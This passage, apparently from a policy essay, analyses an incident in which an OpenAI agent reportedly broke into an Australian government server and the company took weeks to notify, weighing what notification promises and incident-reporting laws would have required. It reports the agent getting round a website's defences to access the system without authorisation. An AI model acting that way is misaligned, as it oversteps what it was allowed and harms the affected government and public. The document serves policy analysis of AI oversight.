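| 10 September | OpenAI emails a Services Australia inbox for tip-offs from the public | 83 |
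| 11 September | The agency's cybersecurity team sees the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability | 88 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute learn of it | 92 |

OpenAI found the breach during a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". For at least 29 days afterwards, the company knew of a hole in a government server that the government didn't know about. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, about a week before the company formally told the government about the breach.

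Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, said OpenAI had taken "way too long" and called the way it gave notice "unacceptable", according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later apologised to a parliamentary inquiry. He conceded that the company had treated the breach as a technical matter and should have contacted officials directly, according to Cumhuriyet's *OpenAI, Avustralya'da kırılan güveni yeniden kazanmak için çalışacak*, which cites the Guardian. OpenAI told CNBC that it discovered the activity in August and then informed the authorities, according to Reporter.gr's *Νέο καμπανάκι για την ΤΝ*.

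### What a notification promise would have required

The delay shows what can happen without a notification promise, but not what happens when a company drops one, because OpenAI's Preparedness Framework never included such a promise. It also gives a test for the promises that companies have made.

Most of these commitments wouldn't have required OpenAI to tell the Australian government in August that its agent had broken into a server. If OpenAI had made Anthropic's old promise to notify the US government, it might have told that government in the spring that the agent's underlying model was dangerous, but it wouldn't have had to tell Australia about the breach. The Seoul commitments refer to companies' home governments, which for OpenAI doesn't mean Australia's. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute urged OpenAI to commit to notifying authorities when a model crosses a risk threshold,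 but that wouldn't clearly have covered this breach either.

California's law probably didn't apply. Nobody was killed or injured, and the agent got round a website's defences, which isn't obviously the same as deceiving its developer to escape monitoring. If the breach had counted as a critical safety incident, OpenAI would have had until about 27 August to report it to an office in California. Australia imposed no such duty, and HeadTopics reports that the agent broke no current Australian law.

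OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework came closest, because its incident procedure includes deciding whether to contact anyone the law doesn't require it to contact. OpenAI contacted the agency whose server its agent had entered, so it may have followed that procedure even though it took four weeks.

A useful promise would have needed a different trigger, a deadline and a named recipient. Under a promise to tell any affected government, through a senior official, within 72 hours of finding an intrusion, Australia would have heard by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did. The recipient matters too, because another nine days passed after OpenAI's email before the prime minister's office heard of it. The slow agency is partly to blame for that delay, but a telephone call to the national cyber security coordinator would have been hard to overlook.

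For the first 54 of the 83 days between the breach and the email, OpenAI didn't know what its agent had done. No notification promise could have shortened that period, which depended on how well the company monitored its own systems, an inward-facing practice. Better notification could have shortened the total delay by about a third.

### How soon a gap shows

A company that promises to publish a report with each model has to keep that promise at every release. If it releases a model every two months, outsiders have six chances a year to notice a late or missing report just by checking its website. If the company drops the promise, they will soon see the gap, unless a law still requires some version of the report. The main claim, that the loss of outward-facing promises is hard to see, is therefore weak for promises to publish.

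The public can take longer to notice when a company cuts back on consulting outside testers. Testers may notice at once that a company has stopped calling them, but a non-disclosure agreement can limit what they say. A company can also use fewer testers or give them less time without ending the practice. Audits with unpublished findings, like those OpenAI promised, are even harder to follow, because there is no regular public document that people would notice was missing.

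Dropping a promise to warn governments may have no visible effect for years. In most years nothing happens that calls for a warning, so a company that has made the promise and one that hasn't will both send none. Outsiders can tell them apart only in an emergency, and only if it becomes public. Australians learned how late OpenAI's notice was because their prime minister announced it. If the agency had repaired the server and kept quiet, the public would not have known about the 83-day delay.

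The remedy comes after the missing notice has done its damage, and it applies to the next case. On 10 November Australia's government accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the breach, including one to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). The review itself created no duty and set no start date, as EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes, and the government plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic have both told Australia's parliament that they support mandatory incident reporting, according to *Inteligența artificială a accesat fără autorizație un sistem guvernamental*, an article on the Romanian news site Ziare. Either company could promise Australia that it will report incidents before the law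 requires it.
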